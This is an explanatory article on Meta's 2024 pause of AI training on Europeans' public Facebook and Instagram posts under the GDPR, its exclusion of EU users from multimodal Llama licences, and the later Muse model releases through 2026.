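# Meta's 2024 pause of AI training on EU users' posts and its refusal to license multimodal Llama in the EU

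## The two decisions and the rules behind them

In June 2024 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, paused a plan to train its language models on the public posts of European adults. In July it announced that it would not release its next Llama models, which would work with images as well as text, in the European Union.

The June decision was about whether Meta could train its models on what people in the EU had posted on Facebook. The July decision was about whether people and companies in the EU could download a finished model and build products on it. The two are easy to confuse because they came about a month apart and Meta blamed European regulators for both, but neither entailed the other. For instance, Meta kept offering its text-only Llama models to Europeans during the training pause.

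The pause also delayed the European launch of Meta AI, a chatbot assistant inside Meta's apps that answers questions and generates images. In May, Meta had said in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* (2024) that it hoped to bring its AI features to Europe by the end of the year. On the day of the pause, Stefano Fratta wrote for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) that without local data the company could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch Meta AI there for the time being.

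Meta attributes both decisions to privacy law. *Scoop* (2024), the Axios article that broke the story of the July decision, reported that Meta's difficulty was with the EU's existing data protection law, not the newer AI Act.

### What the GDPR requires

That law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. It covers "personal data", meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and it covers nearly anything an organisation might do with such data, including collecting, storing and using them. Training a model on people's posts therefore counts. (The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up in *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), but the events of 2024 took place under the original text.)

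The definition has no exception for information that is already public. A holiday photo that anyone can see on Instagram still relates to the person who posted it, and perhaps to other people in the frame. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, takes this for granted in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), which refers to people's opportunity to object to the processing of their public posts. Meta did not argue otherwise, and named a legal basis under the GDPR for using the posts.

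An organisation needs such a basis because the GDPR makes processing unlawful without one. Article 6(1) of the GDPR contains six:

- the person has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with that person;
- a legal obligation requires it;
- it protects someone's vital interests;
- it serves a public task;
- it serves the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or of a third party, and the interests and rights of the people affected do not override them.

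The argument over Meta's plan was about the first and last of these, consent and legitimate interests. Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Someone who ignores a notification has not consented, which is why people call consent opt-in. A company relying on legitimate interests needs no agreement and can use a person's data unless they opt out.

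That default matters a great deal because Meta has so many users. noyb (2024), a Vienna privacy group that Max Schrems chairs, said about 400 million Europeans would have to object, and presumably most people never act on a notice about a privacy policy. noyb considered opt-in consent "the logical choice". Fratta defended legitimate interests as the most appropriate basis for using public data at the scale that AI training needs.

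The GDPR gives legitimate interests the same standing as the other five legal bases, as the European Data Protection Board (2024) noted in *Guidelines 1/2024*, its guidance on the subject. But a company cannot use them as a catch-all. To rely on them, it must pass all three steps of a test. The Board published the guidelines for consultation in October 2024, some months after the pause, but it took the test from earlier judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, including one from July 2023 in a case that Meta had brought.

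The first step is to identify the interest, which must be lawful, real at the time and precisely stated. Meta said its interest was in models that understand European languages, cultures and trending topics.

To assess necessity, the company next has to ask whether it could reasonably reach its goal just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. In Meta's case, one might ask whether licensed text or posts from users who had agreed would be enough.

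In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people affected. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines list factors to consider, including the nature of the data, the effect on people, what they could reasonably have expected, and any safeguards. Careful lawyers could disagree about the result. For example, someone who wrote a public post in 2010 chose to make it public, but could hardly have expected a company to train a language model on it.

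The company carries out this assessment itself, before it starts, and bears the burden of proof if a regulator later challenges the result.

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can also object at any time to processing based on legitimate interests, "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. It must also explicitly draw people's attention to this right. Meta used an objection form to meet these duties, and Fratta promised that Meta would honour every European objection, which is more than Article 21 requires.

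A stricter rule applies to sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal, for example, a person's health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data the person has "manifestly made public", but not legitimate interests. The "manifestly made public" exception might well cover a woman's public post about her own cancer treatment. It is much less clear that it would cover her brother's public post about it, since she did not publish anything. Facebook presumably holds many posts of both kinds, and according to noyb, Meta has said in the past that it cannot tell sensitive data from other data.

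### Why an Irish regulator acts for the whole EU

National authorities enforce the GDPR, with one or more in each country. A company with users everywhere would otherwise have to deal with all of them separately, so the GDPR provides for a lead authority, which is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. For Meta that country is Ireland. Ireland's authority, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), explains in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) that it also leads for many other large technology firms. This gives a regulator in a small country an outsized role.

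The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of its work with these firms before any formal case exists. It describes its supervision of AI products as a voluntary process, separate from its inquiries, in which it tries to influence a product's design before launch. The June pause came out of this kind of contact. In its three-sentence statement *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the DPC welcomed the pause and said that it followed "intensive engagement" with the company.

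If the DPC opens a formal case as lead authority, Article 60 of the GDPR requires it to send a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists of the heads of the national authorities and the official who supervises the EU's own institutions. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and its decision binds the DPC. According to noyb, the Board overruled the DPC in an earlier case about Meta, and the company received a large fine.

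The Board can also give an opinion on a general question when an authority asks for one, even when no dispute is pending. The DPC asked for such an opinion on AI models in September 2024, and the Board issued it that December.

These procedures take time, and a company might finish training a model before they end. Article 66 of the GDPR provides a faster route for exceptional circumstances. If an authority in, say, Norway (where the GDPR also applies) sees an urgent need to protect people, it can impose a provisional measure without waiting for the DPC. The measure has legal effect only in that authority's own territory and lasts at most three months. The authority can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also request a decision from the Board without first imposing a measure if it thinks the competent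 regulator has failed to act.

The Board had already issued two urgent decisions involving Meta and the DPC, in 2021 and 2023. noyb asked for the same procedure when it filed complaints in eleven countries in June 2024.

The United Kingdom has left the EU and is outside this system, but it kept a law that Axios describes as nearly identical to the GDPR. Its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies that law. Meta's plan also covered British users, and the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) said that Meta had responded to the regulator's request to pause.

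### Llama and its licence

A trained language model is mainly a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that runs them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Meta lets people download Llama's weights. They can then run the model on their own computers, train it further for a special purpose and build it into a product. Meta cannot see what they type into the model or what it produces, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

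Meta AI is an assistant that Meta runs for the users of its apps, unlike Llama, which companies can download and run themselves. Meta builds the assistant on its own models, but a business in the EU could use Llama even when no consumer there could open Meta AI.

Meta keeps its rights in the model and grants permission to use it through a licence, so people who download the weights may not do whatever they like with them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets the user run, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, on several conditions, including following a separate acceptable use policy. Meta can therefore exclude a group of users through a passage in that policy, without any technical barrier, and this is how it later excluded people and companies in the EU. In its answers to developers, Meta calls the licence a "bespoke commercial license", which is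 more exact than Fratta's description of Llama as "open source".

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data. According to Axios, the models Meta planned to withhold would reason across video, audio, images and text, and Meta wanted to use them in products such as smartphones and its Ray-Ban smart glasses.

The first release was narrower than that. Llama 3.2, which came out in September 2024, could process images and text. Meta (2024) explained at its Connect conference that its engineers took two existing text-only models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and trained an extra set of weights, or "adapter", that let them take in images. The resulting models had 11 and 90 billion parameters. The release also included two small text-only models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters (Meta, *Llama 3.2*, 2024).

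So Europeans could license Llama's text-only models but not its multimodal ones. The text-only models included Llama 3.1, which Google's cloud service had added in July, as Barkley (2024) mentions in *Meta's Llama 3.2 is now available on Google Cloud*.

### The AI Act and the order of events

The AI Act is a separate EU law. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) describes it as a single framework for all member countries, with duties that depend on how risky a use of AI is. In July 2024 the law was complete but not yet in force. The EU published it on 12 July, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) by KAN, a German workplace-safety body, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its rules for general-purpose models such as Llama took effect only on 2 August 2025, according to the timetable in the Belgian regulator BIPT's *Application of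 the AI Act*.

The main events of 2024 ran as follows.

| Date (2024) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Meta informs the DPC that it plans to train its language model on adults' public posts | Data Protection Commission |
| 22 May | Meta begins to notify users in Europe | Fratta |
| 6 June | noyb announces complaints in eleven countries | noyb |
| 10 June | Meta publishes a defence of the plan | Fratta |
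| 14 June | Meta announces the pause; the DPC welcomes it | Fratta; Data Protection Commission |
| 14 June | The ICO welcomes the pause in the UK | ICO |
| 26 June | Meta's new privacy policy was due to take effect | noyb |
| 12 July | The EU publishes the AI Act | KAN |
| Mid-July | Meta says it will not release multimodal Llama models in the EU | Axios |
| Later in July | Llama 3.1, a text-only model, becomes available | Barkley |
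| 1 August | The AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
| September | The DPC asks the EDPB for an opinion on AI models | Data Protection Commission |
| 25 September | Meta releases Llama 3.2, with its first multimodal models | Meta |

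## The June 2024 pause of training on Europeans' posts

On 22 May 2024 Meta began telling its European users that it would train its models on what they had posted publicly. In the statement of 10 June, Fratta listed public posts, public comments, and public photos with their captions. Meta excluded private messages with friends and family, and everything from the accounts of Europeans under 18. However, according to The Journal's *Facebook will soon use your photos, posts and other info*, the Data Protection Commission said in May that Meta would use "posts not comments". The BBC's *Plans to use Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI criticised* included comments and added Stories, the short-lived posts on Facebook and Instagram.

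Meta's new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June, and training would presumably have begun soon afterwards. It was already using public posts for its AI products elsewhere in the world. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in February that users had publicly shared hundreds of billions of images and tens of billions of videos, and that this "unique data" was central to Meta's AI plans, the BBC reported. In the EU, Facebook had about 261 million monthly users and Instagram 264 million, according to company figures in heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being*.

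### The objection form

Meta sent Europeans more than two billion in-app notifications and emails about the plan, so most users must have received several. A user who opened the in-app notification found a link on the words "right to object". To use it, the user had to:

1. log in, unless already logged in on that browser;
2. select a country and type in an email address;
3. explain how the use of the data would affect them;
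4. enter a confirmation code that Meta sent by email.

Reaching the objection form from Meta's email was harder. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2024), the Irish version of its case, users who logged in from the email landed on their newsfeed instead of the form and had to go back to the email and click the link again. Meta had put a personal token in each link, so noyb argued that it could have let users object with one click, like the "unsubscribe" link in a newsletter.

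Meta said that its objection form took three clicks to reach, had fewer fields than its competitors' forms and suited people with a lower reading age. Guro Skåltveit, a communications director at Norway's data protection authority, filled in the Facebook and Instagram versions in one minute and had both objections accepted 30 seconds later, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet*. But her office was hearing from many people who got an error message they did not understand, often because they were not logged in on the same browser.

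Requiring users to explain their objection is harder to defend. noyb tested the form with the words "no reasons given", and Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds. *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* (Wolters Kluwer, 2024) also reports a confirmation within seconds for an objection that gave no reason. The GDPR allows a company to ask for grounds, but nobody at Meta can have weighed the answers that quickly, so the question could only discourage people from objecting. Still, the instant approvals fit Meta's promise to honour every European objection.

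Even when Meta accepted an objection, its effect was limited. If a user objected before training began, Meta would leave their data out of that round and all later ones, but an objection made after that would apply only "going forward". Meta said it might still use information about people who had objected, or who had no account, if they appeared in someone else's public photo. A second form covered personal data that Meta had obtained from outside its platforms. It asked for a prompt that had made the AI produce the information and a screenshot of the result, which a person could hardly supply before the model existed.

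### The complaints and the dispute over scope

On 6 June noyb announced complaints to the authorities of Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. The Norwegian Consumer Council joined the complaint in Norway. noyb asked the authorities to halt the plan at once, investigate it fully and prohibit any such training without opt-in consent.

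noyb was objecting to a much larger plan than the one Meta described. It read the new privacy policy as covering nearly everything Meta had collected since 2007, including private posts, likes, tracking data from other websites and chats with businesses. The only exception it found was for private messages between individuals. Meta had said in May that it would use public information, and it repeated this in June.

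noyb treated Meta's privacy policy as the legally relevant document. The passages it quoted allowed Meta to use information "to develop and improve artificial intelligence technology" and did not limit this to public posts. Meta had stated that limit in its announcements and to the Data Protection Commission (DPC). Meta's version is better supported as a description of what it was about to do. noyb's own complaint quotes the DPC's statement that Meta would use only posts shared with "a public audience", and the DPC confirmed in 2025 that private posts were not in scope. But noyb had a fair point that users should not have to rely on a blog post for a limit that belongs in the policy.

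The disagreement matters because some of noyb's legal arguments are much stronger if the plan covered private data.

### The plan under the three-step test

noyb argued that Meta failed every step of the test for legitimate interests: interest, necessity and balance.

noyb's first objection to Meta's claimed interest was that Meta had named no purpose. noyb argued that "artificial intelligence technology" is only a means, which could serve a chatbot, a credit-rating system or targeted political advertising. This is a good criticism of the privacy policy, but it has less force against Fratta's statement, which came four days after the complaint and named large language models, the features they would power and the local knowledge they were supposed to gain.

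noyb also relied on C-252/21, a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Meta's use of personal data for advertising. noyb said that the Court had denied Meta any "legitimate interest" in advertising, so that the company could not have one in something vaguer. That overstates the passage noyb quotes. The Court wrote there that users' interests and rights "override the interest of that operator" in personalised advertising. In other words, Meta had an interest and lost at the balancing step. The judgment is therefore a serious problem for Meta, but at the third step of the test, not the first.

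Finally, noyb argued that making money is not a legitimate interest, and that the examples in the GDPR's recitals are mostly defensive, such as preventing fraud and securing networks. But the recitals also mention direct marketing, which is not defensive.

Meta argued that it needed Europeans' public posts because models trained without them would not accurately understand regional languages, cultures or "trending topics on social media". noyb replied that other developers had built AI systems with far less data, and that Meta had not proposed to limit how old the posts could be or to remove names and other identifying details.

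Some of noyb's examples are not relevant. It mentioned "reactive machines", which need no past data, but Meta wanted to train language models, which need a great deal. Its argument about the age of the posts is stronger. A post from 2009 may help a model learn colloquial Danish but will not help it learn current trends. Meta did not publicly explain why it needed the whole archive, or why posts from people who had agreed to their use would not have been enough.

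Pointing to its competitors does not help Meta's case much either. Fratta wrote that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. If so, they had built leading models without Meta's archive of Facebook and Instagram posts, which suggests that a company can do without the archive. Meta could answer that those models have less information about European life than they should, but it published no comparison.

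In weighing its interests against users' rights, Meta argued that the intrusion was small because people had chosen to make the posts public and training would pick up patterns, such as colloquial phrases and local references, without building a database of individuals. It also argued that users had received notice and could object, and that it was more transparent than companies that had already done the same thing.

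noyb's best answer concerned what people could have expected. The Court held in C-252/21 that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Advertising was at least a known part of Facebook's business. It would be odd if someone who joined in 2007 should have expected AI training instead. Inger Lise Blyverket, the director of the Norwegian Consumer Council, made the same point about family photos and holiday pictures in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024). (Meta's exclusion of minors applied to their own accounts, so it did not obviously cover a parent's public photo of a child.)

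The comparison with advertising is imperfect. Personalised advertising uses a person's data to decide what to show that person, whereas training mixes it with the data of millions of others, which may affect each individual less. But noyb stressed that an advertiser can stop using a profile, while Meta offered no way to remove a person's posts from a trained model. noyb also cited another judgment, SCHUFA, in which the Court had required a company to stop processing data from a public source once the source had deleted it. On that reasoning, Meta would have to act when a user deleted a post it had already trained on.

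Sensitive data raises a separate difficulty, because legitimate interests do not exempt a company from the ban on processing it. noyb cited a finding by Austria's Supreme Court that Meta's processing did not distinguish sensitive data from other data. Simon McGarr, an Irish solicitor, told The Journal that Meta could not lawfully use posts about medical conditions or sexual orientation on this basis. Meta's likely defence was that users had "manifestly" made such posts public. Under C-252/21, that defence works for likes, shares and similar entries only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. Many public posts might meet that standard, but posts about someone else's illness would not.

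noyb made further arguments about Meta's market power and about whether it had collected the data lawfully in the first place. Its claim that the data was "largely" non-public carries little weight once one accepts Meta's account of the scope. Even so, the arguments about expectations, removal and sensitive data apply to public posts too, and Meta's statements in June did not fully answer them. An expert could reasonably have thought the plan lawful with better safeguards, or unlawful without consent.

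### How the training stopped

At first the DPC seemed satisfied. Its statement, published by The Journal in May, said that its enquiries had already led Meta to delay the launch once, and that these "have been addressed". Meta had agreed to leave four weeks between notifying users and starting to train. The DPC added that it had shared information with its colleagues in the EDPB.

On 4 June the Norwegian data protection authority published a blog post calling the legality of Meta's approach "doubtful", according to noyb. Hamburg's data protection authority had received several complaints and had contacted the DPC. In *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, advised worried users to object before 26 June, because a model's training could not simply be reversed. His office said that European authorities were still working out whether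 Meta could rely on legitimate interests or needed explicit consent.

In a later update, the Hamburg office reported that a meeting with the DPC followed on 13 June. Meta announced the pause the next day.

Accounts differ on who decided to pause the training. Meta cited a "request" from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) on behalf of the European authorities, while the DPC welcomed "the decision by Meta". A month later, Axios wrote that Meta "was ordered to pause". In an article celebrating a preliminary win, noyb (2024) described a "U-turn" by the DPC, which it said had approved the plan and then changed its mind under pressure.

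The evidence best supports the view that Meta paused training at the DPC's request. Neither the DPC nor Meta mentioned a formal order, and Meta, which was complaining about the regulator's intervention, would have had good reason to mention one. noyb protested the same day that nothing had made the commitment legally binding. *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence*, from Poland's Personal Data Protection Office, likewise describes Irish discussions "resulting in" a suspension by the company. But a request from a regulator that can prohibit the processing is hard to refuse, so the DPC's wording makes the decision sound freer than it probably was.

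noyb was right that the DPC's position had moved, since a regulator whose enquiries Meta had "addressed" in May was asking for a delay in June. "Approved" is too strong, however. The DPC had not published any finding that the plan was lawful.

Why the DPC asked for the pause is less clear. It gave no reason at the time, as heise online noted. In 2025, the DPC said only that it had reviewed Meta's initial correspondence, found "a number of issues" and passed on its concerns. The sequence of events in June and Meta's remark that the DPC made the request on behalf of other authorities suggest that those authorities had put pressure on it. noyb's complaints probably added to that pressure, but the Norwegian authority had spoken out two days before noyb filed them.

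Britain's ICO said that it passed on concerns from British users and asked Meta "to pause and review" its plans. Switzerland, which is also outside the EU, came last. Its data protection commissioner wrote to Meta on 17 June, and the company confirmed that it would not train on Swiss users' data either, according to the FDPIC's *Meta* (2024).

Meta felt that the regulators had treated it badly. It said it had informed them in March and incorporated their feedback. Axios later reported Meta's claim that this feedback had been minimal, and that a couple of weeks after the pause it received dozens of questions from authorities across the region. The claim about minimal feedback fits poorly with the DPC's account that its enquiries had already delayed the launch once before June.

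### "A step backwards" or "collective punishment"

In its announcement on 14 June, Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" and said it remained "highly confident" that its approach was lawful. It also postponed the European launch of Meta AI, which it said would be second-rate without local data.

Schrems said this read "a bit like 'collective punishment'" because the whole continent would go without the new product if one European insisted on their rights. He argued that Meta could offer its AI in Europe if it asked people for consent.

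Schrems was right that the pause did not forbid Meta to launch an assistant. The DPC had welcomed a halt to training on Europeans' posts, and its statement did not mention offering Meta AI to them. Meta held the product back on its own commercial judgment about quality, and perhaps partly because of the pressure this would put on regulators. But consent would not have been as simple as he suggested. Most users would probably have ignored the request, leaving Meta with a smaller and less representative set of posts. A user's consent also does not settle the rights of other people in their posts.

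Much of the press followed Meta in treating the training pause and the delayed assistant as one story. Bloomberg's *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern* (Baker, 2024) led with the delay to Meta AI and attributed it to the DPC's request. Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024) also led with the product. ITPro's *Meta delays plans to train AI using European user data* led with the data and attributed the pause to a backlash from privacy groups. Mobile World Live called the DPC's step a "request" in one sentence and an "order" in the next, which may help explain why accounts of the pause still differ.

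heise online was more sceptical of Meta's motives. It found it hard to verify whether the company cared about the EU's economic and social well-being, and suggested another reason for wanting the posts, namely that AI developers could run short of training data within a few years. In Norway the pause was political news. The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, called it "a wise assessment" and said she would raise the matter with Meta the following Monday, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta utsetter omstridt KI-praksis i Europa*.

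### What became of the complaints

The pause removed the urgency that noyb had cited in requesting a fast decision. Austria's data protection authority rejected the request on 9 August 2024, partly because Meta had already paused the training, and forwarded the complaint to the DPC three weeks later, according to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. The Italian and Norwegian authorities also forwarded the complaints they had received to the DPC.

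So it was again up to the DPC, the regulator noyb trusted least, to decide whether the original plan was lawful. The DPC sent noyb a preliminary draft decision on the Irish complaint in April 2025, a month before Meta began training under a revised plan. It issued its decision on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists the case as "Lost".

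## The refusal to license multimodal Llama in the EU

On 17 July 2024, a month after the training pause, Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model within months but withhold it from the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A spokesperson confirmed this to the Guardian, whose report also ran in the Irish Examiner as *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*.

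Meta's statement mentions only one model, but Axios reported that Meta would also withhold future multimodal models. That made the refusal a standing policy, and neither newsroom reported any conditions for ending it.

Meta would not license its multimodal Llama models to European companies, although it called the licence open. The effect on finished products, such as the phones and Ray-Ban glasses in which Meta wanted to use the models, was less clear. Axios thought the decision might also stop companies outside the EU from selling products in Europe that used the models.

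Meta still planned to release a larger text-only version of Llama 3 in the EU, and did so later that month as part of Llama 3.1. The Guardian noted that Meta had not trained its text-only models on its EU users' data. Meta also planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom. The UK's privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's, but Meta told Axios that it did not see the same level of uncertainty there.

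### The exclusion clause in Llama 3.2

Meta put the refusal into effect when it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Section 1(a) of the licence grants "worldwide" rights to use, modify and distribute the models. The EU exclusion is in the separate acceptable use policy, which is equally binding because the licence incorporates it by reference.

For any multimodal model in Llama 3.2, Meta does not grant the license rights in section 1(a) to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there. The restriction does not apply to "end users of a product or service" that incorporates such a model. Nils Durner, a developer, quoted these terms on his blog when the models came out (*Multi-modal Llama EU availability*).

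The EU exclusion is oddly placed in Meta's acceptable use policy, which mostly lists things that nobody may do with Llama, such as creating malware or running critical infrastructure. The exclusion depends on who the user is, however harmless the use. It would prevent a company in Berlin, but not one in Boston, from using the model to describe photographs to blind people.

The clause covered the two larger models, which could process images, while the two small text-only models remained available. Meta had built the larger models by adding image processing to text-only models that Europeans could already license, so European developers lost only the ability to use Llama with images.

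If the GDPR was the obstacle, it is surprising that the clause covers only the EU. The GDPR applies throughout the European Economic Area, which also includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, yet a company in Oslo could license the multimodal models. Meta's lawyers presumably knew the difference, because the licence refers to the European Economic Area elsewhere.

Meta also put a technical barrier on Hugging Face, a website where developers download models. According to Durner, the pages for the multimodal models carried a notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU" and that it could not be downloaded from the EU.

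The download block and the clause exclude slightly different people. The block, as the notice describes it, depends on where someone downloads the model, while the clause depends on where the person or company is based. A German developer visiting New York could presumably download the files but would have no licence to use them. An American company's engineer in Dublin might be licensed to use the model but unable to download it there.

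Neither measure could stop a determined individual, because copies of a downloadable model spread easily and Meta cannot see what people do with them. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which contains the same clause for the next generation of models, gives an email address for reporting "unlicensed uses" and forbids users to circumvent usage restrictions. A hobbyist in the EU probably ran little risk by ignoring these restrictions, but the clause was a more serious obstacle for companies, since investors and large customers often check whether a supplier has the right to use the software in its product.

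Meta invites researchers, universities, government agencies and others to send a detailed request for an exception if its terms prohibit their use of the models. It considers these requests case by case.

### Llama 3.3 and Llama 4

Meta kept the clause in the policy for Llama 3.3, but it had no practical effect because it applied only to multimodal models and Llama 3.3 was text-only. Meta offered Llama 3.3 as a replacement for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

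That changed with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion total parameters. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*, both process text and images within a single architecture. This time Meta did not add image processing to a finished text model, and it released no text-only version.

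The wording of the clause hardly changed, but it now excluded Europeans from all Llama 4 models, because it applies to any multimodal model, even one used only for text. A Belgian law firm that wanted Llama 4 only to summarise contracts would have had no licence, though it could have used one of the text-only Llama 3.2 models.

The Decoder wrongly called the restriction new. Llama 3.2 had carried it since September, though the clause now reached much further. The Decoder also reported that Meta blamed uncertainty about the AI Act, whereas Axios had traced the original decision to the GDPR.

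The practical loss was probably smaller than the legal one, because Llama 4 disappointed many people. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, wrote that Llama 4 was "widely panned as a dud" and that Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. European developers could also download alternatives such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that, by Meta's own account, performed about as well as Maverick on reasoning and coding.

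### Who could still use the models

The clause depends on where a person or company is based, which leaves questions about those with ties to more than one place. Meta answered four of these questions in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The table also includes the simplest case, a start-up in Berlin, for which the answer is clear from the clause itself.

| Case | May they build with the multimodal models? | Reason |
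|---|---|---|
| A start-up in Berlin | No | Its principal place of business is in the EU |
| A US company selling in France a product built on the model | Yes | The company has a licence, and its French customers are end users |
| That company's developers in its Dublin office | Yes | They work under the company's licence |
| An EU resident employed directly by a US company | At work, yes; for their own purposes, no | The company's licence covers only their work for it |
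| A US subsidiary of an EU company | Yes, but its EU affiliates may not take part | The licence belongs to the subsidiary alone |

Axios's worry about products from outside the EU did not come true. In the second case, a company based elsewhere may distribute products containing the models in the EU as part of its normal global business, and its customers there may use them.

So Meta withheld the right to develop with the models and to distribute them, but allowed the use of finished products. Suppose start-ups in Berlin and Boston both want to sell French businesses an app that reads photographed receipts. The Boston company may build the app on Llama 4, using engineers in Dublin, and sell it to those businesses. The Berlin company may buy that app but may not use Llama 4 to build a competing one.

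The same distinction applies to individuals. A programmer in Lisbon who works directly for an American company may adapt Llama 4 for her employer, but she may not run it on her own computer for a hobby project. She may still use someone else's app that contains the model.

Meta's answers about the Dublin office and the US subsidiary are hard to reconcile when an American company employs its Irish staff through a separate Irish company, as many do. Developers can work with the model if the Dublin office is simply part of the American company. But a separate company with its principal place of business in Ireland looks like one of the EU affiliates that Meta bars from development, even though its developers might do the same work. Meta's answer about employees covers people "directly employed" by a company outside the EU, which suggests that the legal structure decides the matter.

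Meta's four answers also don't settle whether a European company may build on a model that someone else runs. The Berlin start-up could send its customers' receipts to an American service that runs Llama 4 and build its app around the replies. It would be a customer of that service and would never hold a copy of the model. But it would not be an end user in the ordinary sense, since it would be selling its own product. A cautious lawyer would probably have told it to ask Meta or choose another model.

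### The Muse models

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a new family. It is multimodal, but Meta did not release its weights. According to Kahn, the model powered Meta's assistant, and Meta offered selected partners a private preview through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on Meta's servers. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

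Meta did offer Muse Spark in the EU. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data and gives the launch day, 8 April 2026, as the date the company placed the model on the EU market. *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation of that summary by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives the same publication date. A separate *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Meta's image model, Muse Image, gives 7 July.

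A company can place a model on the market without offering every feature to every European or giving anyone the right to download the model. By August, Meta was selling a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, through its API with what Meta called expanded global access, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Meta had still not released its weights anywhere.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first Muse model that Europeans could download. It has 30 billion parameters and accepts text, images and video. Meta made it by distillation, training it to learn from a larger model, Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

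Apache 2.0 grants its rights worldwide and has no separate acceptable use policy that could exclude the EU. The Berlin start-up can therefore download Muse Glimmer, modify it and sell a product built on it, on the same terms as its competitor in Boston. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed a "clean Apache 2.0 license" after the "janky Llama licenses of old".

Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a good laptop, but it handles images competently. It scored 74 on MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, close to two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 (73) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 (75).

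This release broke with the policy Meta had announced two years earlier of withholding future multimodal models from the EU. Meta's reasons seem to have had little to do with Europe. In an essay published the same day, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models needed to compete with Chinese ones (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). European developers may have gained access mainly because Meta wanted a licence that developers everywhere would accept.

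Meta did not lift the older restriction at the same time. Later in August, its FAQ still listed the EU exclusion for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, although the website's menu already included Muse Glimmer. European companies could freely use Muse Glimmer, Meta's new multimodal model, but still had no licence for Llama 4, released in 2025.

Along with Muse Glimmer, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Meta still planned to do so in early September, when it launched version 1.3 but had not decided whether to release that version's weights.

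The weights appeared on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the version. The multimodal model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it was releasing the weights under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free. These terms are narrower than those of Apache 2.0, which allows everyone free use.

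It is not clear whether Meta's license for the model covers the EU. Meta's announcement mentions no territorial exclusion, but the exclusion for Llama was in a separate policy, so this one could be too. There is some indirect evidence that Europeans are allowed to use the model. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) points out that one of the companies offering it is Nebius, a Dutch firm. Under a clause like Llama's, Nebius would have needed special permission to run the model, but Meta may well have given it, because large hosting companies often negotiate their own contracts.

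Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model that remains closed. Developers cannot download it in the EU or the US. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that for reasons of safety and capability the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models".

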